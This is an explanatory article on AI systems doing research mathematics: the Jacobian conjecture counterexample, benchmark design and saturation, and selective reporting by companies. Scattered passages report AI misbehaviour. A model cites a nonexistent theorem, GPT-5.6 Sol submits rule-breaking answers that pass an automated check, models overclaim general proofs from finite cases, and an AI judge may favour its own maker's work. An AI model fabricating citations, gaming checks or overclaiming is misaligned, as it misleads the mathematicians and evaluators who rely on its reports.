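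In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map can always be reversed by another polynomial map if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. A map can be reversible near every point without being reversible as a whole. Seen from above, for example, neighbouring steps of a spiral staircase never overlap, but every turn covers the same floor. The Jacobian conjecture is that such polynomial maps cannot behave like this. Stephen Smale included it in 1998 among 18 problems for the next century, according to a New Scientist report reprinted in Human Progress' *AI helps disprove 87 year old mathematical conjecture*.

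On 19 July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample on X. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem and that Claude Fable 5 worked on it during the football World Cup final. The map turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

```
f1 = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
f2 = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
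f3 = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

Checking that the map is not reversible takes a few minutes with pencil and paper. For the input (0, 0, −1/4), nearly everything vanishes and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

```
f1 = −13/16 + 9/16      = −1/4
f2 = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
f3 = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2     = 0
```

The output is the same, so nobody can tell from it which input produced it. A third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), also leads there.

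It remains to check that the determinant is constant. Where x = 0, most of the derivatives drop out and it equals 2 × (8y × 0 − 1 × 1) = −2, whatever y and z are. For other values of x, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, calls the calculation a tedious but simple calculus exercise. A free computer algebra package does it in seconds:

```
from sympy import symbols, Matrix, expand
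x, y, z = symbols('x y z')
u = 1 + x*y
F = Matrix([u**3*z + y**2*u*(4 + 3*x*y),
            y + 3*x*u**2*z + 3*x*y**2*(4 + 3*x*y),
            2*x - 3*x**2*y - x**3*z])
print(expand(F.jacobian([x, y, z]).det()))
```

The program prints −2. Within about a day of Alpöge's post, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also verified the example in Isabelle, a proof checker developed separately from Lean (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The conjecture is still open for two variables (*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

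The formula does not show how Claude found it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao argues that brute force was unlikely to succeed. Three polynomials of degree seven have only 120 coefficients each to adjust, while the determinant could have degree 18, so more than 1,300 coefficients have to cancel.

His post also explains, after the fact, why they cancel. The product of a linear polynomial and a quadratic one is a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same product. But if the linear factor's root differs from the other two, a small change to the cubic moves each root only slightly, and one can still tell which root belongs to which factor. Once a further condition removes the freedom to rescale the factors, multiplication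 can therefore be reversed locally but not globally. It is still surprising that a suitable three-dimensional slice of these pairs has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this by calculation but has no completely satisfying geometric reason for it.

*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) reaches a counterexample by another route. Its author wondered whether x + x²y + x³z could be one of the three polynomials, because it is the simplest natural extension of x + x²y, which cannot work in two dimensions. He had this idea while looking at Alpöge's example, although the reasoning makes the answer look close to existing knowledge.

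Blumberg's judgement that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing" fits the formula alone better than the work that followed. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits Gallagher with an infinite family of examples a day after the announcement and Speyer with a geometric explanation three days later. Gao then extended the mechanism to build maps in every dimension above two for which a typical output comes from as many inputs as one likes. Gallagher, Speyer and Gao supplied the ideas that others can reuse. The result doesn't show whether Claude used the same ideas or found the formula some other way.

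### Obscure problems and famous ones

Bloom considers many of the solved Erdős problems obscure and their solutions routine, but makes an exception for problems 90 (the unit distance conjecture), 146 and 183. All three were famous in their fields, and mathematicians had written many papers with partial results on them. Adamczewski and Bloom call AI's solution of these problems a watershed moment in its ability to do meaningful mathematical research.

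Bloom had made this distinction before the unit distance result. On 16 April 2026 he published a list of his top ten Erdős problems, because the early AI solutions had led some people to conclude that all of Erdős's problems were trivial and nobody had bothered with them. The list included the unit distance problem, for which Erdős had offered $500. Bloom expected AI to make progress on a few of the ten eventually, and was surprised when one was resolved a month later.

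A problem's fame reflects how much effort people have spent on it, not how new its solution is. If dozens of specialists have worked on a problem for decades, they have probably tried the standard methods, so a solution is more likely to contain something they did not think of. But Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggests that well-known problems sometimes stay open because everyone working on them believes the wrong answer, or because the solution needs ideas from a field they don't know. Both explanations fit the unit distance problem.

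In his comments for Alon and colleagues, Bloom writes that a proof of the conjecture would have been "truly incredible". He was less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less still when he saw that it was a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid. He thinks it shows that number theory is more relevant to such questions than mathematicians suspected, but that it adds no powerful new geometric tools.

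### Whether recombination is real research

One could object that combining known techniques is not real research, however famous the problem. The reaction of Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist who leads a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, lends this some support. He first misheard the unit distance result as a proof of the conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because a proof seemed to require a major new idea, while he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He adds that he isn't claiming this is what happened.

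He draws a comparison with the work of Larry Guth and Nets Katz on a related question, how few different distances n points can determine. Their proof brought unexpected tools into the subject, and other mathematicians used those tools to solve many other problems.

The objection would also disqualify a great deal of human work. The people who used sequences of number fields to build codes and sphere packings also applied a known tool to another subject, and nobody doubts that they were doing research. Mathematicians who judged the unit distance proof by the usual standards rated it highly. Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal. He also warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

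Recombination can also produce a technique that others reuse. Researchers adapted the unit distance argument within a week to disprove another major conjecture. But Sawin sees serious obstacles to extending the argument to two of the most closely related problems: the one that Guth and Katz worked on and the unit distance problem in three dimensions.

Gowers offers a way to treat the difference between recombination and new ideas as a matter of degree. He and his colleagues measure a proof's difficulty roughly by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints amount to k yes-or-no choices, an expert without them could try all 2^k possibilities, which is about a thousand for ten choices and a trillion for forty. The measure also has to allow for how surprising a hint is. "Look for a counterexample" is a single choice, but it was worth more than one to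 experts who were sure the conjecture was true.

For the unit distance problem, Gowers thinks the hints would be fairly short and would include looking for a counterexample and trying fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He guesses, in what he calls wild speculation, that the proof by Guth and Katz would need quite a bit more. On this view, AI systems do best on proofs that need few hints but that people had little reason to try, because a model can draw on a vast range of techniques and spend time on unlikely claims.

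The objection is therefore wrong as a definition of research, but it identifies a limit, since recombination can only solve a problem if the necessary tools exist. Litt points out that in his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, well-known problems are seldom solved by a clever argument and usually require new theory. In May 2026 he considered AI's impact there minimal, though he did not expect that to last.

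The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed a test of whether a system can do without existing theory. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes it, a theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. The conjecture limits the size of the terms in a certain sequence of whole numbers. Pierre Deligne completed a proof in 1974 using an elaborate modern theory. A language model trained on the mathematical literature would not qualify, because its training data would include that theory and probably the proof.

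The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may contain a new idea from a model, if the long chain of theta lifts that Claude suggested is as surprising as Alpöge says. Number theorists can judge that only once they understand the proof.

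## Tests, from school exams to unsolved problems

A proof shows that an AI system succeeded once. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often it can do such things. When the best systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them, it is saturated, and researchers write a harder one. Since 2021 this has produced a series of increasingly hard tests, from school arithmetic to problems nobody has solved.

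| Test | Start | Problems | Check | First best score | Latest best score | Saturated? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 2021 | 8,500 school word problems | Program compares the answer | About 55% | 92% (GPT-4, 2023) | After 17 months |
| MATH | 2021 | 12,500 high-school competition problems | Program compares the answer | 5–7% | 94.8% (o1, 2024) | After about 3 years |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Yearly | 6 proof problems | Human markers | 28 of 42 points (2024) | 35 of 42 points (2025) | Gold level after 1 year |
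| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Nov 2024 | 295 problems, undergraduate to advanced graduate | Program compares the answer | Under 2% | 50% (spring 2026, before the correction) | Probably |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 43 research-level problems with known answers | Program compares the answer | 6% | 100% (GPT-6.1 Sol, Sept 2026) | After 14 months |
| Riemann-Bench | 2026 | 25 private research-level problems with known answers | Program compares the answer | 6% | 6% | No |
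| First Proof | Feb 2026 | 10 unpublished lemmas per round | Expert referees | About half | 7 of 10, all systems together | No |
| HorizonMath | March 2026 | 113 problems, 103 of them unsolved | Program tests a formula or object | 7% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 11.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | No |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Jan 2026 | About 15 open problems, later 50 | Purpose-built program for each | None solved | 1 solved by spring 2026 | No |
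| FrontierMath Erdős | Sept 2026 | 68 open conjectures | Lean | 3% | 3% | No |
| OpenProblemBench | Autumn 2026 | 82 open problems in mathematics and physics | Four AI judges | 14% | 14% | No |

Six of the eleven tests date from 2026, and each is slow to mark, very small, or includes problems that may be unsolvable. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thinks such drawbacks are unavoidable. He argued in May 2026, as summarised in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, that a new reasoning test has to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and tasks that human experts still do better than AI.

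### School exams and olympiads

The best system in the paper that introduced GSM8K solved about 55% of the benchmark's test problems. GPT-4 reached 92% in March 2023, 17 months after that paper, though Skuse gives the gap as two years. On MATH, the first models scored 5% according to Skuse and about 7% according to *Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026). An average computer science PhD student scored around 40%.

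Both benchmarks are public, so their answers may have been in a model's training data. In 2024 two groups tried to measure how much this affected scores on school problems. Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of about 1,000 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text, as one would expect if they had partly memorised it. The strongest models of the time showed almost no drop.

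Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple instead rewrote the old problems. For GSM-Symbolic, they turned 100 of them into templates and varied the names and numbers. Scores fell when only the numbers changed, even though the problems required the same reasoning. In another variant, they added a sentence that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. For example, the answer to the problem about Ali's and John's schools would still be 150 if it mentioned that ten of Ali's students wear glasses. Such additions cut some models' scores by up to 65%, though the strongest models again lost less.

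Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that a GSM8K score could overstate how well a model would do on unfamiliar problems, and by how much. Their findings are not grounds for dismissing later results on problems written after the models were trained, such as the six new olympiad problems each year.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Garre and colleagues note that the threshold for gold was 29. The two systems did not work under contest rules, because people first translated the problems into formal language by hand and AlphaProof took three days in total to solve its three problems. A year later Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, which the olympiad's coordinators certified as gold. An experimental OpenAI system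 also solved five. Both worked from the ordinary wording of the problems and within the contestants' time limit.

Time limits matter more than a headline score suggests. On the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, the company Axiom Math reported that its system solved all 12 problems in Lean, eight by the end of the contest and four over the following days.

Even a perfect olympiad score would be evidence of ability in only a narrow range of mathematics. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and the organisers exclude calculus. They want problems that need little theory and depend on a clever idea, whereas much of research mathematics needs a lot of theory and depends less on a clever idea.

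### FrontierMath and its faulty problems

Epoch AI built FrontierMath to test knowledge of that theory. Mathematicians wrote several hundred unpublished problems for it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take several days. The AI system can run Python while it works. It then submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula, and scores one point if the answer is right.

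The best models of late 2024 solved under 2% of the original FrontierMath problems, now called Tiers 1–3. By spring 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 50%. Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025, and Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* records o4-mini as the leader at launch, with three of 48 problems solved (6.25%). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* then reported that GPT-5 Pro had solved six. A second run also solved six, and the two runs together solved eight different problems.

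Scores rose the rest of the way in about a year. Garre and colleagues cite 48% for a Google system. In September 2026 QbitAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which would be 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, using Epoch AI's data file, lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% in a run that began on 29 September. A model that solves all of Tier 4 presumably solves nearly all of the easier tiers too.

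Part of the rise came from corrections to the test. In May 2026 Epoch AI used AI systems to help review the problems, and they flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After people had checked these reports, the final count was higher, at 42%. The corrected version of 12 June changed 135 of the 350 problems and dropped 12 more. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems were faulty. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

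When a test's answer key is wrong, a model that is better at the problem is more likely to be marked wrong. A model can also correctly solve a problem as written but miss the intended answer because the wording is wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public sample problem with such a wording error, for which several models had been giving 281718171540, the correct answer to the misstated question.

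The faults also throw doubt on an earlier estimate. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled dozens of runs by many models and found that 57% of FrontierMath problems had been solved at least once. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* concluded that the total would probably stay below 70% even with unlimited retries. In one check, GPT-5 got about 100 more attempts at each of ten problems it had never solved, and it solved none. Errors in the answer key probably account for some of this apparent limit, since better reasoning does not help a model match a wrong answer.

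The scoring can also give a system too much credit, because only the final answer counts and the system may be unable to prove it. It might compute a few small cases in Python, find a pattern and extrapolate. A twelve-digit answer is too long to guess blindly, but a system can still calculate it from a pattern it never justified. A mathematician who wanted to publish the result would still have to prove it.

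OpenAI's role raises a different doubt, because the company funded FrontierMath and can see some of the problems. In the first version of Tier 4, it had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. If that access had helped GPT-5 Pro, the model would probably have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. It solved three of the 28 and five of the 20. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the access didn't help, and a score of 100% would require solving the held-back problems anyway.

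Riemann-Bench, from the data company Surge AI, is designed to avoid faulty problems. Two experts must solve each of its 25 problems without seeing the writer's solution. The problem writers themselves often needed weeks to solve them. The problems are private, which makes contamination unlikely but also prevents outsiders from checking them.

Garre and colleagues ran each model 100 times on every problem, with web search and Python. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each succeeded in 6% of runs, or about 150 of 2,500. This average doesn't show how the successes are distributed across problems. They could come from two problems that the model solves 75% of the time, or from ten that it solves 15% of the time.

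For someone who can check answers cheaply, the second case is much better. If a model succeeds in c of n runs on a problem, the chance that k runs drawn from them include at least one success is

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 15 successes in 100 runs, pass@1 is 15% and pass@10 is 82%. A score therefore means little unless it comes with the number of attempts allowed.

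Garre and colleagues describe a failure that would be hard to spot from the outside because the argument had the outline of a proper solution. Asked to count certain algebraic objects, the model recast the problem in terms of a theory that does not apply, cited a nonexistent classification theorem by an "M. Getz", and derived the answer 2²⁹⁹ from it. These results come from models older than GPT-6 Astra, so the 6% is probably out of date. Since Garre and colleagues wrote that research-level mathematics remained beyond current systems, Tier 4 has gone from about half solved to completely solved.

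### First Proof: unpublished lemmas

Mathematicians spend much of their time on lemmas, the smaller statements they need to prove a theorem. First Proof tests whether AI systems can help with those. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians, among them the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, published ten questions that had come up in their own research. For each question they had a proof of roughly five pages or less, which they had not shown to anyone. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did best and solved about half.

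The first round was a trial. For the second, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, which removes the doubt about how much human help went into an answer. The thirty referees judged the resulting 39 proofs without knowing who or what had written them. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, 7 of the 10 problems had at least one proof that passed.

This figure combines four systems, so on its own it shows only that the best one solved between two and seven problems. A mathematician with access to all four could have had seven of the ten lemmas proved, if someone was willing to sort the good proofs from the bad. Each round has ten problems, so a single problem changes the result by ten percentage points.

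Unlike any test of open problems, First Proof has the advantage that each question is known to have an answer of modest length, so a system's failure cannot be attributed to the question. Adamczewski and Bloom suspect that such problems may not be hard enough for current systems. But the problems are close to what a working mathematician would want to hand over on an ordinary day, so a high score might be better evidence of everyday usefulness than solving a famous problem.

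### Open problems with answers a program can check

HorizonMath uses only problems that are hard to solve but whose answers a program can check, so it doesn't need referees. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) collects 113 such problems from the research literature. Ten have known solutions and are used for calibration.

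One of the unsolved problems is related to the Sidon sets described earlier. The task is to find seven lists of six increasing whole numbers, each starting at 0, so that no difference between two numbers in the same list is repeated anywhere in the seven lists. Each list has 15 differences, so there are 105 in all, and the largest number in the lists must be at least 105. In the best published solution it is 112. A system passes if it finds a solution where the largest number is 111 or less, which a program can check in a fraction of a second.

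Other problems ask for an exact formula. An integral from a calculation about spinors, which physicists use to describe particles such as electrons, equals roughly 1.77425, and the paper it came from gave no closed form. GPT-5.4 Pro found one:

```
Γ(1/4)² / (8√π)  +  Γ(3/4)² / √π
```

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits.

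GPT-5.6 Sol has the best overall score, with 13 of 113 problems solved. Seven of those were calibration problems that people had already solved, and the other six were among the 103 open problems. Experts checked those six solutions. Wang and colleagues rate three of the six problems as within reach of known techniques and three as needing significant new insight.

Like AlphaEvolve's search, the method leaves out most open problems, which ask for a proof of a general statement. Passing the check also doesn't always prove that an answer is correct. HorizonMath accepts a formula that matches to 20 digits, and two different expressions can agree that far, though they rarely do so by accident.

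A program also checks only what its author thought to check. The surest way to match an integral to 20 digits is to compute it numerically, but this does not produce a formula. The rules forbid it, and a language model checks the answers for violations. One configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 problems within the rules and gave 50 more answers that had the right value but broke the rules. Without the language model's check, its score would have been 53% instead of 9%.

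Such a check also cannot verify a correct negative answer. If it is impossible to get the seven lists below 112, every submission will fail, and a system that proved the impossibility would get no credit.

The same difficulty affects FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI launched in January 2026 with a separate checking program for each problem. Adamczewski and Bloom report Epoch AI's estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution.

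This collection is distinctive because mathematicians nominated the problems and an editorial board graded them by importance. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the first problem solved, a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to prove it. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained the solution with GPT-5.4 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved it too. The board had graded the problem "moderately interesting", its lowest grade. Brian expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal.

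Some problems are hard to check mechanically even though every case can be computed. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the study of Dyck paths, which are routes across a square grid from one corner to the opposite one, going up or right at each step and never dipping below the diagonal. On a 3 × 3 grid there are five. The polynomial 1 + 2q + q² + q³, which comes from algebra, specifies that one path should have the value 0, two the value 1, one the value 2 and one the value 3. The task is to find a rule that assigns the right values on grids of every size. In this case a simple rule works, which is to count the whole squares between the path and the diagonal.

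A system could also list the paths in any order and assign each value to the required number of them. This rule fits the polynomial on every grid, and one could even verify it in Lean, but it explains nothing because it puts in by hand the numbers that mathematicians want to understand. Cainelli and colleagues asked experts for a formal criterion for separating natural rules from arbitrary ones and found none. They use a program and then a language model to discard the obvious cheats, and leave the final decision to a mathematician.

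*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 82 open problems from the literature that need a written argument. Each model had up to 12 hours per problem, and four AI models did all the marking. GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of 14%.

The judges behind that average disagreed widely. The four judges passed 15, 13, 9 and 9 of Astra's answers, and all four agreed on only eight. The judge that passed 15 was GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. It passed only one to three answers from each of the five models made by other companies, while the other judges passed two to seven. GPT-5.6 Sol may favor work that resembles its own, or it may notice mistakes that the others miss. Only human experts could settle which, and Li and colleagues say the results need their review.

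The 14% also comes mostly from physics problems. According to one judge, Astra solved eight of the 36 physics problems and one of the 46 mathematics problems, and the other models solved none in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the subjects to how the problems were selected. The mathematics problems include broad old conjectures such as Goldbach's, from 1742, while many of the physics problems involve extending a specific recent construction.

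The judges also recorded whether each answer claimed more than it had established, for example by treating a check of finitely many cases as a general proof. One judge found overclaiming in 76 of the 82 answers from the small model GLM-5.3-Flash and in two of Astra's. That difference may matter as much as the score to anyone who has to read the answers.

### The Erdős problems

FrontierMath Erdős accepts only Lean proofs, so it needs neither a special program for each problem nor a judge. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures so that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives his rough estimate that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026.

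Within the limit of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Over all its attempts, Astra solved problem 74 six times out of six and problem 126 four times out of four, so it didn't just get lucky. These repeats strengthen the evidence that it is better than the other four models, which would be thin if it rested only on two successes against zero.

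Astra nearly scored three, but Adamczewski and Bloom left out its disproof of problem 1 because that attempt cost $405, over the $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices when the test ran, so they used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. As a result, some attempts that were meant to stop at $300 actually cost more than $500.

They also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied setups. These brought the total to five and cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the scored run. One addition was problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture. A tree is a connected graph without loops, and the conjecture is that a graph with n points and at least (k − 1)n/2 + 1 edges contains every tree with k edges, as long as n is larger than k. Astra proved this in one of three attempts, for $363. It also proved problem 571 in one of three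 attempts.

Astra made 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems, between two and five on each, and all of them failed. If its average chance of success had been even 1.7% per attempt, it would have had a 95% chance of solving at least one. It may still be able to solve a few, since a problem it can solve 30% of the time would remain unsolved after three attempts about one time in three. But most of the set is much too hard for this model at these budgets.

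By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's list showed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. This count is not a benchmark score, because it includes solutions from any source, including people, at any cost. Still, it shows that the 3% reflected one model under one budget, and that in less than two months it was no longer a good guide to what AI could do.

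### Why one model can score 98% and 3%

GPT-6 Astra's results on Tier 4 and on the Erdős problems date from the same month but differ greatly, mainly because of how people chose the problems. Tier 4 contains problems that their authors could solve, while the Erdős problems were included because mathematicians have failed to solve them, often for decades and after a great deal of work. A system could match every specialist on what specialists know how to do and still solve none of the Erdős problems.

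The answers also take different forms. A Tier 4 problem needs only a number, while an Erdős problem requires the system to find an argument and write all of it in Lean, along with any theorem it relies on that Mathlib lacks. Epoch AI uses the unit distance conjecture to show how much work this can take. The model's proof was 18 pages long, but a later formalization ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the paper cited. At ten tokens per line and the price Willison used for GPT-6 Astra, writing out that file once would cost $600. A model that found this proof, the most admired AI proof of early 2026, during the test would probably have run out of money before finishing the formalization and scored nothing.

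Budget does not explain the gap. Epoch AI's standard setup for Tier 4 allows a model at most a million tokens per problem, which would cost $50 or less at the same price. The Erdős runs had at least six times that budget.

It is harder to say how much of the remaining gap comes from Lean and how much from the mathematics. Referees could help separate the two by reading prose attempts at the same 68 problems, but this would be expensive. Models write prose on OpenProblemBench, and Astra still solved only about one in 46 of its mathematics problems. This suggests that the mathematics is the larger obstacle, if the AI judges are reliable.

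### What the rungs stand for

A model that passed GSM8K could turn a few sentences into the right short calculation, and one that passed MATH could choose a suitable school technique. Olympiad gold also required complete proofs, but of statements known to be true and provable within hours. By solving Tier 4 problems, systems showed that they know enough specialised theory to compute what would take an expert days. First Proof tests whether a system can prove a colleague's lemma well enough to satisfy a referee, and the best systems now do this for a good share of the problems. HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems require finding a formula or object that nobody had found before, and systems have had isolated successes on both. FrontierMath Erdős tests whether a system can settle questions that specialists cared about and could not answer. Astra settled two of 68 under test conditions.

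The tests increase in difficulty unevenly, and they also differ in subject. Erdős worked mainly in number theory and combinatorics, where a deep question often fits in one sentence. Seven of the 68 Erdős problems are about Sidon sets alone. A problem that takes pages of new definitions to state is awkward to put in Lean and impossible to check with a short program, so fields that depend on such definitions hardly appear in the hardest tests.

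All of these tests start from a precise question that a person has written. None of them scores whether a system can find a question worth asking, notice that a question is badly posed, or invent a definition that makes a problem tractable. Only First Proof's referees grade how well an answer is explained, and no test checks afterwards whether anyone could use the answer. The longest standard run is 72 hours, whereas a mathematician may spend several years building a theory before proving a first theorem with it.

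## What a published success leaves out

Most people outside the AI companies learn what AI systems can do in research mathematics from announcements, not from tests. Readers learn that a system has proved a particular theorem, but a mathematician usually can't tell from the announcement how likely the system is to solve her own problem, what that would cost, or how much of the work she would still have to do.

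In an essay based on his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complains that little of the public evidence comes from controlled conditions. "Successes are announced and failures are not," he writes. He says companies also often don't disclose the computing cost, the amount of human help, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

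### Failures and what they cost

Suppose a company runs a system on 1,000 open problems at $300 each, and the system solves 1% of them. The company announces ten proofs and can truthfully add that each took $300 of computing. But the company spent $300,000 in all, so each success cost $30,000. A mathematician who reads the announcements and pays $300 for an attempt at a similar problem has a 1% chance of getting a proof.

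The ten announcements would look the same if the company had tried ten problems and solved them all. If the company runs the same system on 5,000 new problems of the same kind the following year, it will announce about fifty results, and readers may wrongly conclude that the system has become five times better. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives this missing "denominator", the number of problems attempted, as one reason for keeping a fixed collection of open problems.

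The gap between the two ways of counting can be even larger in practice. GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 Erdős problems across all of Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts. The cheapest solution to each cost $47, $154, $363, $405 and $617. Someone reporting only those figures could have announced five solved problems for less than $1,600. The two researchers spent more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Failures are expensive partly because a successful run stops when it finds a proof, while a failed one tends to use up its whole budget, as all 66 of Astra's failures did in the scored test.

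Companies have a commercial reason to leave failures out. The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities* reports that more than 150 mathematicians backed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which warns that AI developers have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do. Mathematicians seldom publish their failed attempts either, but customers don't use their papers to decide which product to buy.

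Even a published cost can mislead. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" by an internal version of Astra and put the cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent the money on without success. He read the $2,000 as a limit for each problem, but OpenAI's wording suggests a total for all ten, a tenfold difference. The figure was also based on GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, and Astra's turned out to be about twice as high.

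### Human help, earlier literature and other models

A good hint can eliminate most of a system's search, as Gowers's measure of difficulty implies. In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the direction and steered Claude towards combining two specific ideas. Someone with the same model but without those ideas might have made no progress. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the people who obtain such results are probably mathematically sophisticated and have not published their prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much those people contributed.

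Contamination makes a success a poor predictor of how a system will do on problems where the literature offers less help. The extreme case is the ten Erdős problems that GPT-5 "solved" in October 2025, whose solutions were already in print. A milder case is AlphaProof's Sidon set, which a 1975 paper had partly anticipated. Once AI systems have worked through the open problems that old papers partly solve, a model of the same ability will probably solve a smaller share of the rest.

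When a report doesn't compare models, readers tend to credit the one in the headline, although an older or cheaper model might have done as well. Models from three companies could solve the conjecture of Brian and Larson, for example, but only one of five models solved any of the Erdős problems. If nobody tried earlier models on a problem, the date of an announcement may show when AI became capable of solving it, or only when someone first asked a model to solve it.

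A controlled test such as FrontierMath Erdős avoids most of these omissions, because every model attempts the same problems without help and on a known budget. First Proof is another example, and Tao puts the computing cost of its second round at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Companies can also report their own failures. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented its attempts at all ten first-round problems, so readers could count those that failed.

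### The release of 6 October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on GitHub, sorted into 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model produced most of the text. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

The most striking result concerned the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros of the zeta function only in a region beside the line where the real part is 1, and that region keeps narrowing further up the line. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that a strip of constant width contains no zeros. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human would get "an instant Fields Medal" for this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis, released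 six weeks later, implies that such a strip exists, but it does not show that OpenAI's argument is correct.

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, whereas the group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) describes the strip result as one of the few exceptions. The post also quotes a line of the prompt that encourages the model without giving it a mathematical hint: even if a problem is open, "the intention is that you should resolve it".

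If that account is right, people contributed little to most of the results beyond choosing the problems. But outsiders cannot repeat the experiment without the model. Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, advised people to treat the single-agent claim as unverified until outsiders can do so, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

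### Why 372 out of 4,000 is not a success rate

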